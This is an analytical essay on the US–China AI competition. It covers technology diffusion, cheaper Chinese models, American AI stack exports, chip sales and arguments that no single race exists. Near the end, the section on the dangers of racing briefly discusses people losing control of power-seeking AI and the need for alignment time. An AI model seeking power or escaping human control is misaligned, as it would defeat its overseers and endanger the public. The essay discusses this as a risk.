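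The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), an essay by Ding, uses the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970 as its main example. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite and trained about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. By 1970 it spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country. American officials took these figures as evidence that the Soviet Union was a technological juggernaut. But a comparison of technological progress in nine fields ranked it first at pioneering innovations and last at adopting them throughout the economy. The CIA concluded in 1969 that no major Soviet industry used technology as advanced, on average, as its American or Western European counterpart. Soviet productivity growth slowed in the 1970s.

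The example shows that research spending can be a very poor guide to economic power. It is less informative about two market economies, because Soviet managers had little reason to adopt better methods. They had to meet output targets, and stopping a production line to install new machinery could make them miss one. Chinese manufacturers have more reason to adopt better methods, because they face some of the fiercest price competition in the world.

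Ding nevertheless concluded that China had a diffusion deficit too. China ranked 83rd on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States, and its businesses had been slow to adopt industrial software, smart sensors and robots. To measure the supply of ordinary AI engineers, he counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021, China had 29 such universities and the United States had 159.

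Some of this evidence is out of date. China's deficit was measured around 2020 and may have narrowed a great deal since, at least in manufacturing. China has a large lead in industrial robots, and Froman reports that nearly half the manufacturing equipment sold there in 2024 had machine vision, predictive maintenance or autonomous control. The university count is also a rough measure, because a single conference paper is weak evidence of how well a university trains hundreds of undergraduates.

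In October 2025, Ding still thought the United States was well placed to win the AI diffusion race, as long as it did not damage its supply of talent by turning away Chinese students. A few months later he was more worried. He told the South China Morning Post that the Trump administration had acknowledged the problem of slow adoption but had done far more to harm America's capacity for diffusion than to help it.

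### The case for good-enough models

Others agree that diffusion matters most but reach nearly the opposite conclusion about who is likely to win. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), argues that while America concentrates on AGI, Chinese companies pursue three other goals: efficiency, adoption and physical integration. These companies also want excellent models, and a few of their leaders talk about AGI, but a company can succeed at any of the three goals without the world's best model.

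Efficiency means getting more performance out of each chip. Chinese developers have had to work on this because American export controls limit their compute. Some of their models activate only part of the network for each word. Others store their parameters with less precision, a technique called quantisation. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory a model needs, and using 4 bits cuts it to a quarter. This matters for diffusion because a factory or a clinic can then run the model on cheaper machines of its own. Chan acknowledges that Chinese developers have probably also gained from training on the outputs of American models, but doesn't think this explains most of their progress.

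Adoption means getting people and firms to use the models. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so companies can use them without paying for every query. The American company Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent because its chief executive considers the model good, fast and cheap.

Chan uses "physical integration" to mean putting AI into machines. Chinese carmakers have added voice assistants and driving software to their vehicles, and several phone makers have released phones whose AI can operate other apps, although WeChat and some other major apps have restricted this. Driverless delivery vehicles and drones are becoming common in Shenzhen and Shanghai. China has an advantage here because it already makes many of the parts, such as batteries, sensors and motors, cheaply and in large numbers.

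A country can gain more from a worse AI model if its people use it for more of their work. In a hypothetical example, one country's AI saves 30% of the time on each task where people use it, but they use it for only a tenth of their work, so the country saves 3% of its working time. A rival's AI saves only 20%, but people use it for a third of their work, so the rival saves nearly 7%.

In an April 2026 working paper, Harvard researchers Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire call China's strategy for spreading AI use across its economy "diffusion-forward". According to a summary of the paper in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, the central government sets goals, local governments turn them into mandates, and more than 2,000 state-backed funds invest in the companies that carry out those mandates.

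Their main example is UBTECH, a Shenzhen company that makes humanoid robots. The city of Liuzhou, a centre of car manufacturing, invested 200 million yuan in UBTECH to bring it into the local supply chain. The company also gained land and industrial customers. Its plant there reportedly made its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December. This shows that China can scale up production quickly, but not that the robots do useful work. A factory that buys robots because the local government wants it to would add as much to the production total as one that buys them because they are useful.

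In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen says that the robots' hands still lack human dexterity and that models trained on text are poor at judging distances and anticipating moving objects. He expects these problems to take perhaps five to ten years to solve, if engineers can solve them. The paper also notes that AI deployment is concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai, which is awkward for a strategy meant to spread it.

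Hospitals seem to have moved faster. Gradient Flow's *The Real AI Race*, a commentator's blog post, reports that many Chinese hospitals were using DeepSeek's models within weeks of their January 2025 release, for tasks such as sorting pathology slides and writing discharge summaries. Similar uses in America would still have been going through pilots and privacy reviews. But installing a medical tool quickly is only an advantage if the tool works, which a simple count of adopters doesn't measure. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an American example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Hospitals adopted a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in practice it missed about two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

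Whether a model is good enough also depends on the job. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time is excellent for drafting a letter that somebody will check. But if it must complete 100 steps in a row without correction, it will succeed about 37% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and any one of them ruins the result. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time. A small difference between models can therefore determine whether a firm can hand over a long job. The argument for good-enough models is strongest for short, repetitive or easily checked work, which includes much manufacturing and office work, and weakest for long projects that AI agents carry out alone.

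It is also unclear whether China is ahead in diffusion. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that surveys of AI adoption in the two countries contradict each other. Ding, Chan and Chen also disagree about what causes diffusion. Ding emphasises engineers spread throughout the economy, and suggests that decentralised systems may be best at training them because they can respond as demand changes. Chen emphasises government mandates, state capital and large manufacturers willing to adopt the first robots. They could therefore agree that the country using AI most widely will win, but disagree about which country that will be.

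### How much history can prove

Three industrial revolutions are very few cases from which to derive a law. Ding gets more than three comparisons from them by studying the losers as well as the winners, but Britain's outcome doesn't distinguish between the two theories. The argument depends mostly on Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union, which each led in some kinds of invention but failed to become the most productive economy. Each also had other problems, so a sceptic can explain each failure separately.

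Ding has tried to get around this by running a statistical test on a larger group of countries, and found that those better at training software engineers also used computers more. This supports the link between skills and diffusion, but it can't show that diffusion turns a country into a great power, since hardly any of the countries in the sample could have become one.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two other reviewers in the roundtable, raise a more serious difficulty. They want to know in advance which institutions are good at spreading a technology. If we recognise good institutions only by whether the technology spread, the theory can't be proved wrong. Ding concedes that he does not specify the exact form these institutions take, because it has varied from evening lectures to computer science degrees, but says they have always served to teach many people the relevant engineering skills.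 Someone could test this by counting the people with those skills today, as Ding did with universities, and seeing whether the count predicts which country gets more out of AI.

Drezner wrote the sentence that sums up the leading-sector theory, but he accepts in his review that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors. He still doubts that Ding's alternative helps governments, because it is hard to know which technologies are general-purpose until they have spread. Ding answers that researchers can get early signs from patents by counting how many different fields use a technology's vocabulary. Drezner's objection is much weaker for AI, since people already use it for programming, medicine, customer service and scientific research. There is much more disagreement about how fast AI will raise productivity.

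### Whether AI will spread like electricity

An AI agent can do some of the work of introducing AI to a company, whereas a dynamo could not rewire a factory. The agent can write the software that connects a model to the company's records, explain the new system to the staff and fix it when it breaks. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might therefore become the main driver of its own diffusion. AI also needs less new equipment than electricity did, because most offices already have computers and an internet connection.

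If AI can do much of its own installation, Ding could still be right that the country that uses AI most widely will become the most powerful, but a broad base of engineers would no longer be the reason. A firm in rural Iowa or Qinghai could rent an AI engineer instead of hiring a human one. The best models and the compute to run them would then help a country spread AI as well as develop it, and the contrast between sprint and marathon would weaken.

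Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the main reason to doubt that diffusion will be quick. They regard AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving rapidly, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly and so determine the pace. In drug development, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, and an AI agent can write up the trial, but clinical trials still take years because researchers have to give patients the drug and wait to see what happens, and because regulators demand strong evidence of safety.

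The three researchers do not treat such bottlenecks as permanent. They want to know whether computer simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently, and they have founded a research organisation, STABL, to study such questions. They write about society in general, but their argument also applies to competition between states. If institutions limit how quickly AI is put to use, a country can gain an advantage by changing its rules and working practices, even when its models are no better than its rival's. Such changes can also do harm, for example by removing safety checks that work.

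How quickly AI can remove these bottlenecks also depends on how well it handles tasks that lack clear instructions or an easy way to check the result. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. They had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Reorganising a hospital is more like open-ended research than a programming test, because nobody can specify beforehand exactly what would count as success. But this result applies to the agents of 2026, and the researchers plan to repeat the test regularly as models improve, so later results could count against their view.

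Fast uptake by individuals doesn't refute them. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), the text of remarks to a meeting of historians, describes people's adoption of generative AI as so normal that it is boring. Somebody can start using a chatbot in an afternoon. But factory owners had also adopted electricity when they bought one large electric motor, and most of their gains came later.

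### If AGI is unlike earlier technologies

Steam engines, machine tools and computers all needed people to work with them. A system that could do most of what those people do would be more like a new workforce than a new tool. Someone who expects AGI soon can therefore accept all of Ding's history but deny that its lessons apply to AGI.

Chen replies that even having AGI would not be enough to deploy it successfully in factories. He gives the example of Tesla, which may have the best driving software in the world but still needed years of work with factories and suppliers before it could make competitive electric cars in large numbers. This is a good argument about economic growth, since a rival with more factories might put AGI to work faster.

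The case for wide use does not rule out the possibility that a country could use a brief lead to sabotage its rival's AI projects, and Ding does not claim that it does. Such sabotage would require a few very capable systems in the hands of one government, not wide use across the economy. In testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Ding (2023) said that his findings were about long-run economic growth and had less bearing on other ways in which AI might affect national security. He said that measures of invention might rightly come first in judging a country's prestige, control of supply chains or military power.

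In "Engines of Power" (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe used the history of electricity to argue that the military effects of general-purpose technologies are broad and delayed, and favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. If AI follows that pattern, diffusion matters for military power too. But we can't learn much from the history of electricity about cyber attacks, which are the most likely way to use a brief lead.

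### Evidence that would favour each side

Since the theories make different predictions about timing, productivity figures should eventually help decide between them. Ding's theory would gain support if AI's largest effects took a decade or more to appear and then showed up in many industries at once, or if countries using models six to nine months behind the frontier grew as fast as the country that made the best ones. The leading-sector theory would gain support if most of the gains stayed with chipmakers and AI developers. Chan notes that spending on data centres already makes up a large share of American growth, but this doesn't support either theory yet, because building them raises output before anyone knows whether they will make the rest of the economy more productive.

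Researchers could test the role of engineers sooner by comparing similar firms that use the same AI models. If firms with few technical staff gained as much as firms with many, AI would probably be installing itself, and the number of trained engineers would be a poor guide to which country will win. If firms with more engineers gained much more, Ding's explanation would hold for AI as it did for computers.

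Believers in a sprint would be proved right if agents could do open-ended research well enough to speed up AI development severalfold, and the gap between the leader and everyone else then widened. If agents passed the reviewers' test but the gap didn't widen, Ding's theory would still stand. When an interviewer asked Chen what would persuade him that the frontier was decisive, he answered that frontier progress and diffusion would probably reinforce each other. That may well be true, but it makes his version hard to refute, since he could fit almost any breakthrough into it. A clearer test would be whether a country several years behind the frontier could keep up in productivity just by using older models more widely.

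## Winning as supplying the world's AI

A country can also try to win by getting other countries to use its AI. Several people in and near the Trump administration define victory this way. On 10 June 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, told a conference in Washington that America would have won if its technology made up "80 percent of global compute" in five years' time, MeriTalk reported. CIO Dive quoted him as saying that if Huawei had 80% of the market instead, "that means we lost". In September 2025 Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, said that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025).

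The market is for the *AI stack*, the layers that an AI service depends on: chips, data centres, models and applications. Sacks has used different measures of success in this market. In June he counted computing power, but in Pittsburgh the next month he spoke of American companies' share of the market, according to Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, quote a version in which 80% of the world uses the American stack. These measures can give different results. If a Kenyan bank runs Alibaba's Qwen model on Nvidia chips rented from Amazon, the computing power is American, the model is Chinese, and most of the money goes to Amazon and Nvidia. If every bank in Africa did the same, the American and Chinese governments could both claim to be winning.

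Sacks did not say what a 60–40 split would mean. A country could also reach an 80% share in 2030 and lose that share by 2035, so he was describing a strong position in a continuing rivalry.

The best argument for wanting that position comes from the history of undersea telegraph cables. Before the First World War, British companies owned most of them. Within hours of declaring war in 1914, Britain cut Germany's cables in the Channel, and Germany had to send many of its overseas messages by radio or over lines that Britain could tap. In 1917 British codebreakers read a German offer of alliance to Mexico that had passed over one of those lines, and publishing the offer helped bring the United States into the war. America already had the more productive economy, but Britain could do this because other countries depended on its network. A country that supplied the world's AI might likewise be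 able to refuse service to an enemy or find out what its customers were doing, even if it didn't reach AGI first or make the best use of AI at home.

American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy that Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien helped found, makes the fullest case for this view. It argues that American AI has to win on quantity and price as well as performance, so that foreign governments and firms choose it over Chinese alternatives. It warns that otherwise China could, within a few years, offer developing countries a complete AI stack and bind them to Chinese technical standards.

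### The American export programme

On 23 July 2025, the day the action plan came out, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of whole AI stacks. The law firm Baker Botts lists the stated goals as American leadership and less international dependence on adversaries' AI. Consortia of companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November 2026 the department chose the first 33. Each package covers hardware, data, models, security and applications, and American diplomats offer them to foreign buyers from a "menu", according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). The chosen companies get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. From 30 November companies could also apply for help with a single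 deal, without offering every layer.

Being listed on the menu does not guarantee a sale. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that the government might simply approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. Salesforce, for example, leads one of the 33 consortia and says governments in more than 30 countries already use its technology. One rough test is to follow the companies behind the 45 applications that the department did not choose in November. If they go on to sell about as much abroad as similar companies on the menu, the programme is adding little.

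Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Mitre see another weakness in America letting market forces direct its investment abroad. They argue that the money goes to wealthy partners, while China offers adequate, subsidised systems to poorer countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The largest recent deal, with Qatar, fits their description. On 23 November the American government agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to the country through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

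### How a supplier keeps its customers

A large market share isn't worth much if customers can leave next month. They will usually stay if switching costs more than it saves. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on Nvidia chips and could save $2 million a year with a rival's chips. If rewriting and retesting its software costs $5 million, it needs two and a half years to break even, and by then the new chips will be getting out of date. A second company spends $1 million a year on an AI model it uses over the internet, and a rival model costs half as much. If testing the new model costs $50,000, the company breaks even in about five weeks. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a chip supplier can keep customers more easily than a model supplier.

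Much of the difficulty of leaving Nvidia comes from software and habit. Programmers have used its CUDA software since 2007 to run general computations on its chips. Few AI researchers write CUDA code themselves, but they use tools such as PyTorch, which rely on libraries that Nvidia has spent years tuning for its hardware. Students learn on Nvidia chips, and companies then hire people who know them. Anyone who moves to Huawei's chips has to replace those libraries and track down errors that few people have seen.

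In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that CUDA gets too much of the credit and that the biggest gains come from designing the model, its low-level code and the chip together. DeepSeek shaped the specialised parts of one of its models to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and the model runs poorly on Google's chips. If Patel is right, AI agents that translate code will not be enough to let Nvidia's customers switch to other chips, because the model would also need redesigning. But Huawei can benefit in the same way, because Nvidia will find it hard to win back a Chinese developer that has designed a model around Huawei's chips.

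A lead in sales can also sustain itself through revenue. Designing a chip or training a model costs the same however many people use it, so a supplier with more customers can spend more on the next generation or charge each customer less. The extra revenue helps only if it reaches the companies doing the research. Axios noted in 2025 that the Trump administration was demanding a cut of Nvidia's and other chipmakers' sales to China, which left them less to invest.

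Influence over standards is harder to turn into an advantage. The International Trade Administration wants the next generation of AI infrastructure to rest on American "technology, standards, and values", but a common standard can also make it easier for customers to switch suppliers. Many developers, including DeepSeek, accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced for its own models, so a customer can often replace OpenAI's model with a Chinese one by changing a few lines of code. Kahl and Mitre are more concerned about political norms, since a government that buys a Chinese system may get surveillance and censorship tools with it.

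The last mechanism is the power to cut off supply. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court, but by then the refiner had moved its email to an Indian provider. The case shows how quickly a cloud company can cut off a customer. But each use of this power gives other customers a reason to keep an alternative ready, so a supplier has the most leverage over customers who never expected to be cut off.

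These mechanisms do not work equally well at every layer.

| Layer | What a customer must do to leave | What the supplier can cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Buy new machines, adapt the software and perhaps redesign the model | New chips and support, while the old chips keep running |
| Cloud services | Move data, security settings and staff routines | The whole service, at once |
| Closed models | Change the connection and repeat the tests | Access to the model, at once |
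| Open-weight models | Download another model and repeat the tests | Only future versions |
| Applications | Move records and retrain staff | The application, if it runs on the supplier's servers |

Customers can leave a model more easily than any other layer of AI, though this may change as agents build up months of a company's records and working habits. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place on a coding leaderboard in July 2026, Sacks warned that America was in danger of losing, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). A leaderboard doesn't measure market share, but his alarm makes sense because customers can switch models within weeks. An August article in Fortune (2026) argued that, despite cheap Chinese models, America would stay dominant as long as it controlled the data centres, cloud services, servers and undersea cables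 they depend on.

The American government seems to prefer exports that leave American companies in control. Of the 300,000 chips for Qatar, up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), a rule from November, requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. The bureau cites the risk that chips will be diverted. The exemption may also make it easier for a Brazilian company to rent American chips from Amazon than to own them, and Amazon can cut off a renter's access.

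### What Chinese developers gain from giving models away

Chinese AI companies have spread their models mainly by publishing the weights. According to Brookings, they hope free models will attract a community of developers to whom they can sell support and integration. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are also expanding their AI cloud services abroad, especially in emerging markets. A company that tries Qwen for free may later pay Alibaba to run it, because running a large model well takes expensive hardware and skilled staff.

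But a rival can rent out the same model. When an American cloud company serves Qwen, it keeps the fees, and Alibaba may earn nothing. Users can also change the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons, such as those about Tiananmen Square. A Chinese developer cannot withdraw a model that someone has already downloaded, and often does not know who is using it.

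The developer of an open model does gain some influence. Most users will not retrain the model, so they keep its political omissions and the design choices that suit its maker's preferred chips. Since an open model soon becomes outdated, they also depend on the developer for its successor. A free model also holds down the price that OpenAI or Anthropic can charge for a similar one, which leaves them less revenue to develop their next generation. China could gain from this even if its own developers earned very little.

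China's government has begun to consider how tightly to control AI exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July report that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including core technologies for large language models, AI chip design and AI that writes malicious code, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The commerce ministry took comments until 15 November. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

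The draft sets different rules for different ways of supplying a model. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and other online services without a licence. A Chinese company that ran a restricted model in its own cloud abroad could qualify for easier treatment, such as an automatic licence. Installing that model on a foreign customer's machines might need an ordinary licence, because the technology would leave China.

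The controls don't cover technology that is already public, through a release or an academic paper, and new open-source exports could qualify for automatic licences. If the ministry keeps these provisions, a developer could find it easier to release a model to the whole world than to install it privately for one foreign bank. That would make sense if China wants its models to spread, and not only to keep the technology secret. The ministry says that it wants to prevent misuse and that most AI technology will remain freely exportable. It would still learn from automatic licences what was leaving the country, and it could make them harder to get later.

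### What the market-share figures count

Chinese models lead on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing and downloading open models. Brookings reports that they have overtaken American models in total downloads, and that in early 2026 developers uploaded more models derived from Chinese originals than from American ones. A download shows only that a computer fetched the files. One company may download the same model hundreds of times as it starts new servers, while another downloads it once and serves millions of people. Derivatives are better evidence that developers are building on a model, but many attract no users, and companies keep their most valuable adaptations private. Neither figure includes closed models such as GPT or Claude, which are American companies' most important products.

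Krishnan suggested counting tokens, the fragments of words that models read and produce, but Axios noted that this would be hard, especially for Chinese technology. When a company runs a model on its own machines, nobody outside the company can count the tokens. The most quoted figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many different models. According to *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, by the venture capital firm Wing, Chinese open-weight models handled about 61% of OpenRouter's tokens by May 2026.

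OpenRouter's customers are not typical. Activant Capital, another investment firm, says they tend to be startups and people running early experiments, while large companies usually buy directly from the big cloud providers. It estimates that OpenRouter handles 5–10% of the world's tokens, but this is probably far too high. Activant also reports that Fireworks, a company that runs models for others, processes 25 trillion tokens a day, about nine times as many as OpenRouter. If OpenRouter had even 5% of the world total, Fireworks alone would have about 45%. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 43 trillion a day. Even counting only these three companies, OpenRouter's share would be below 4%.

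Chinese models' share of revenue may also be much smaller than their share of tokens. If they cost a twelfth as much per token as the others, about the discount Wing reports for one DeepSeek model, their 61% of the tokens would bring in only about 12% of the revenue. American companies could also be running many of those Chinese models on Nvidia chips, and that computing would count towards an American victory under Sacks's June definition.

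The figures for chips and cloud services show America ahead, but they too are imprecise. The 300,000 chips for Qatar are the most that the government has agreed to authorise, not the number delivered. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) reported Krishnan as saying that Elon Musk planned to be using a million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by early 2026, so the Qatar deal is small beside one American buyer's plans. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took roughly 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, but that figure includes their huge home market and much ordinary computing, such as storing files, so it does not measure AI exports.

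### Whether to sell chips to China

China is the hardest case for anyone who defines winning as market share. If winning means that the world runs on American technology, selling chips to the second-largest economy looks like part of winning. American Global Strategies comes close to saying this. It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will have a significant presence in the Chinese market, and that controls on general-purpose AI technology may no longer be useful. It also argues that the controls will hurt China less and America more as Chinese substitutes improve.

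At an Axios event in September 2025, Krishnan made the narrower argument that America was selling China only small numbers of older chips, and that every sale slowed Huawei's progress by taking revenue from it. Amodei argued at the same event that the policy was self-defeating, because even older chips help Chinese developers improve their models, which then compete with American ones around the world. They could agree that market share matters and still disagree about chip sales, since Krishnan was worried about losing the market for chips and Amodei about losing the market for models.

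The effect of selling Nvidia chips to China depends on whether Huawei could make more chips than it does. Suppose Chinese companies want three million chips and Huawei can make only one million. If Nvidia sells them another million, Huawei still sells everything it makes, and China's computing power doubles. If Huawei could make three million, Nvidia's sales would replace a million of Huawei's and leave China with the same number of chips. Krishnan's argument depends on something like the second case, and Amodei's on something like the first. American-led restrictions on chipmaking machines make the first case more likely. The argument for selling China chips is therefore weaker for an official who wants to keep those restrictions than for one who would lift them too.

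China has also been a reluctant customer. In September 2025 it told its large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips. After Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, a more powerful chip than those Krishnan had defended selling, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, as Brookings notes. This suggests that Chinese officials agree with Krishnan that Nvidia's sales would hurt Huawei. America also cannot make China dependent just by offering to sell it chips, because Beijing can let in enough for the developers that need them most and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei.

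The American government does not seem to rely fully on keeping China dependent. Renting chips to China would keep it more dependent than selling them, because an American supplier could switch off a rented chip but not one in a Shanghai data centre. Yet the November rule restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to stop those companies from training advanced models on American chips. It agrees with Amodei that the computing power they would gain matters more than keeping them as customers.

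Data on Huawei's sales could settle part of the dispute. If Huawei sells more chips whenever Beijing keeps Nvidia's out, Krishnan is right that imports would displace Huawei's chips. If its sales stay the same because its factories are already full, imports mostly add to China's supply. People would still weigh the result differently depending on when they expect the contest to be decided. A million extra chips in Chinese hands matter a great deal to someone who expects AGI within a few years, while someone who expects a rivalry lasting decades might accept them to keep Huawei from earning the money for its next generation of chips.

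## The view that there is no single race to win

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the AI race with China "isn't a race and isn't worth running". People who reject the race often make these two claims together, but either could be true without the other. The United States and China could be competing in several fields, with no final winner in any of them, and still be wise to compete hard. Or there could be a single race with an enormous prize, and running it could be disastrous for either country. The first claim depends on whether a lead in one field brings a lead in the others, and the second depends on how dangerous it is to hurry.

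### Five races

Kahl and Mitre count five races between the two countries. The table gives their judgement of the American position in July 2025.

| Race | What it is about | American position |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Building the best models | Narrowly ahead, but the lead is fragile |
| National security | Getting AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies | Slow procurement and late access to new models, while China can direct commercial technology to its military |
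| Economy | Using AI across industries and coping with job losses | Ahead in software, behind in manufacturing |
| Global supply | Providing the AI stack to other countries | Investing in wealthy countries, neglecting poorer ones |
| Race to the bottom | Cutting corners on safety to keep up | As tempted as China |

Some people define victory as building the best models, others as using AI across the economy or supplying the rest of the world. Kahl and Mitre treat these as separate contests and add another in military use. In a podcast interview, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), Kahl explained that commanders have to observe a battlefield, make sense of it, decide and act. He thinks AI may help most with making sense of it, because armed forces collect far more data than people can read. Some Ukrainian drones already use AI for the last step, with image-recognition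 software that steers the drone to its target when jamming cuts the pilot's connection. A country with the best models could still be weak in this contest if its armed forces took years to buy them.

The race to the bottom is a side effect of the other four races, and nobody wants to win it. It belongs with the claim that racing can leave everyone worse off.

The number of races depends on how one divides the field. Christopher Chivvis, who interviewed Kahl, suggested three. Kahl's Foreign Affairs essay *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) lists four areas of competition: frontier models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technologies and standards that other countries use, and AI in physical systems such as robots and weapons. Kahl argues that an edge in one area does not automatically bring an edge in another. He therefore expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American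 companies sell the best AI services while Chinese companies spread cheaper models around the world and put AI into machines and factories. He argues that Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers made this outcome more likely, because those customers don't need the best chips for that kind of work.

So far the areas look fairly independent. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, while Alibaba planned about $53 billion over three years. That spending has not given the United States a lead in factory robots. But today's AI cannot run a factory. A system that could design robots, reorganise a supply chain and fix the Pentagon's procurement would turn a lead in models into a lead in all the other contests. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion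 can therefore accept Kahl's list and still think the innovation race will decide the rest.

### Where being first matters

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist interviewed by Sweet (2026) in *Who’ll win AI race?*, doubts that the race has a finish line. He compares the leading AI companies to carmakers who keep raising a car's top speed, from 300 miles an hour to 400 and then 500. Racing drivers would care, but 100 is fast enough for most people. Furman says the very best AI matters for cybersecurity, espionage and some cutting-edge research, and its location affects who gets rich from owning shares in the companies. For most other purposes, he expects people to manage increasingly well with less capable AI.

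He also doubts that one AI company will take most of the market, as Facebook did in social networking. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, but a Claude user loses nothing when a friend uses ChatGPT. He expects copying between countries to go in both directions.

Furman's exceptions are important because they include cyber operations, which are also the most likely way for a country to turn a brief lead into a lasting one. Being first could matter little to most of a country's economy but a great deal to its intelligence agencies. The comparison with cars may also understate the demand for better models. Roads and reflexes limit how much speed a driver can use, but a model that makes fewer mistakes can take on longer jobs.

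Dan Wang, who put the American lead at six to nine months, wants to replace the race with a different goal. His annual letter for 2025, quoted in Sam Roggeveen's Lowy Institute column *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, says that the two countries need to "win the AI future". For the United States, this would mean generating more electricity, reviving manufacturing and getting companies and workers to use AI, as well as building good models. Wang thinks AI is important, but he does not believe it will give either country a decisive strategic advantage. If an American company reached superintelligence, he thinks Chinese companies would probably follow closely, as other countries followed America in building nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* makes the same comparison and notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

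Roggeveen recommends the letter but notes that the race for the first atomic bomb did matter. The Second World War would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built one before the United States. During the Cold War, it was less clear that coming second, third or even fourth mattered so much. On this view, whether AI is a race depends partly on how powerful it becomes and partly on whether America and China are fighting for survival or only for advantage. A race could therefore begin or end without any change in AI. Worsening relations over Taiwan, for example, could start one.

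"Winning the future" is a sensible programme, but it is as vague as the slogan it replaces, because a government could do everything on Wang's list and still not know whether it had won.

### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that an American race to superintelligence would carry three dangers. The first is that the United States could lose. In their view, China does not yet seem determined to reach superintelligence, so by racing, the United States might draw in a competitor that would otherwise have stayed out, and then lose to it.

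The second danger is war, which they describe starting in several ways. Faster weapons leave governments less time to make decisions, which tempts them to automate those decisions. A weak nuclear power losing ground might even automate the decision to launch, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Military AI is also hard to assess because satellites can photograph missiles but can't show how good a model is. Two governments might therefore both enter a war expecting to win, and one might not know that the other had already hacked its systems.

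Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a country would deliberately start a war to stop its rival's AI project, because politicians may regard superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. But in the Cuban missile crisis the United States risked nuclear war to prevent a change in the balance of power, and a government that saw an intelligence explosion under way in its rival's data centres might do the same.

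The third danger, which sets an AI race apart from earlier arms races, is that people lose control of the AI. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Racing would leave less time to solve the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI to pursue the goals its designers intend. It would also encourage secrecy, making public debate and joint research harder.

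Effort in an AI race can cancel itself out, whereas a country that builds more missiles than its rival at least makes itself less likely to be outgunned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has a 50% chance of coming first, and that whoever comes first has a 10% chance of losing control. The country then has a 45% chance of coming first and staying in control. If it hurries, its chance of coming first rises to 60%, but the winner's chance of losing control rises to 25%, so its chance of coming first and staying in control is still 45%. If its rival then hurries too, the country's chance of coming first falls back to 50%, and its chance of also staying in control falls to 37.5%.

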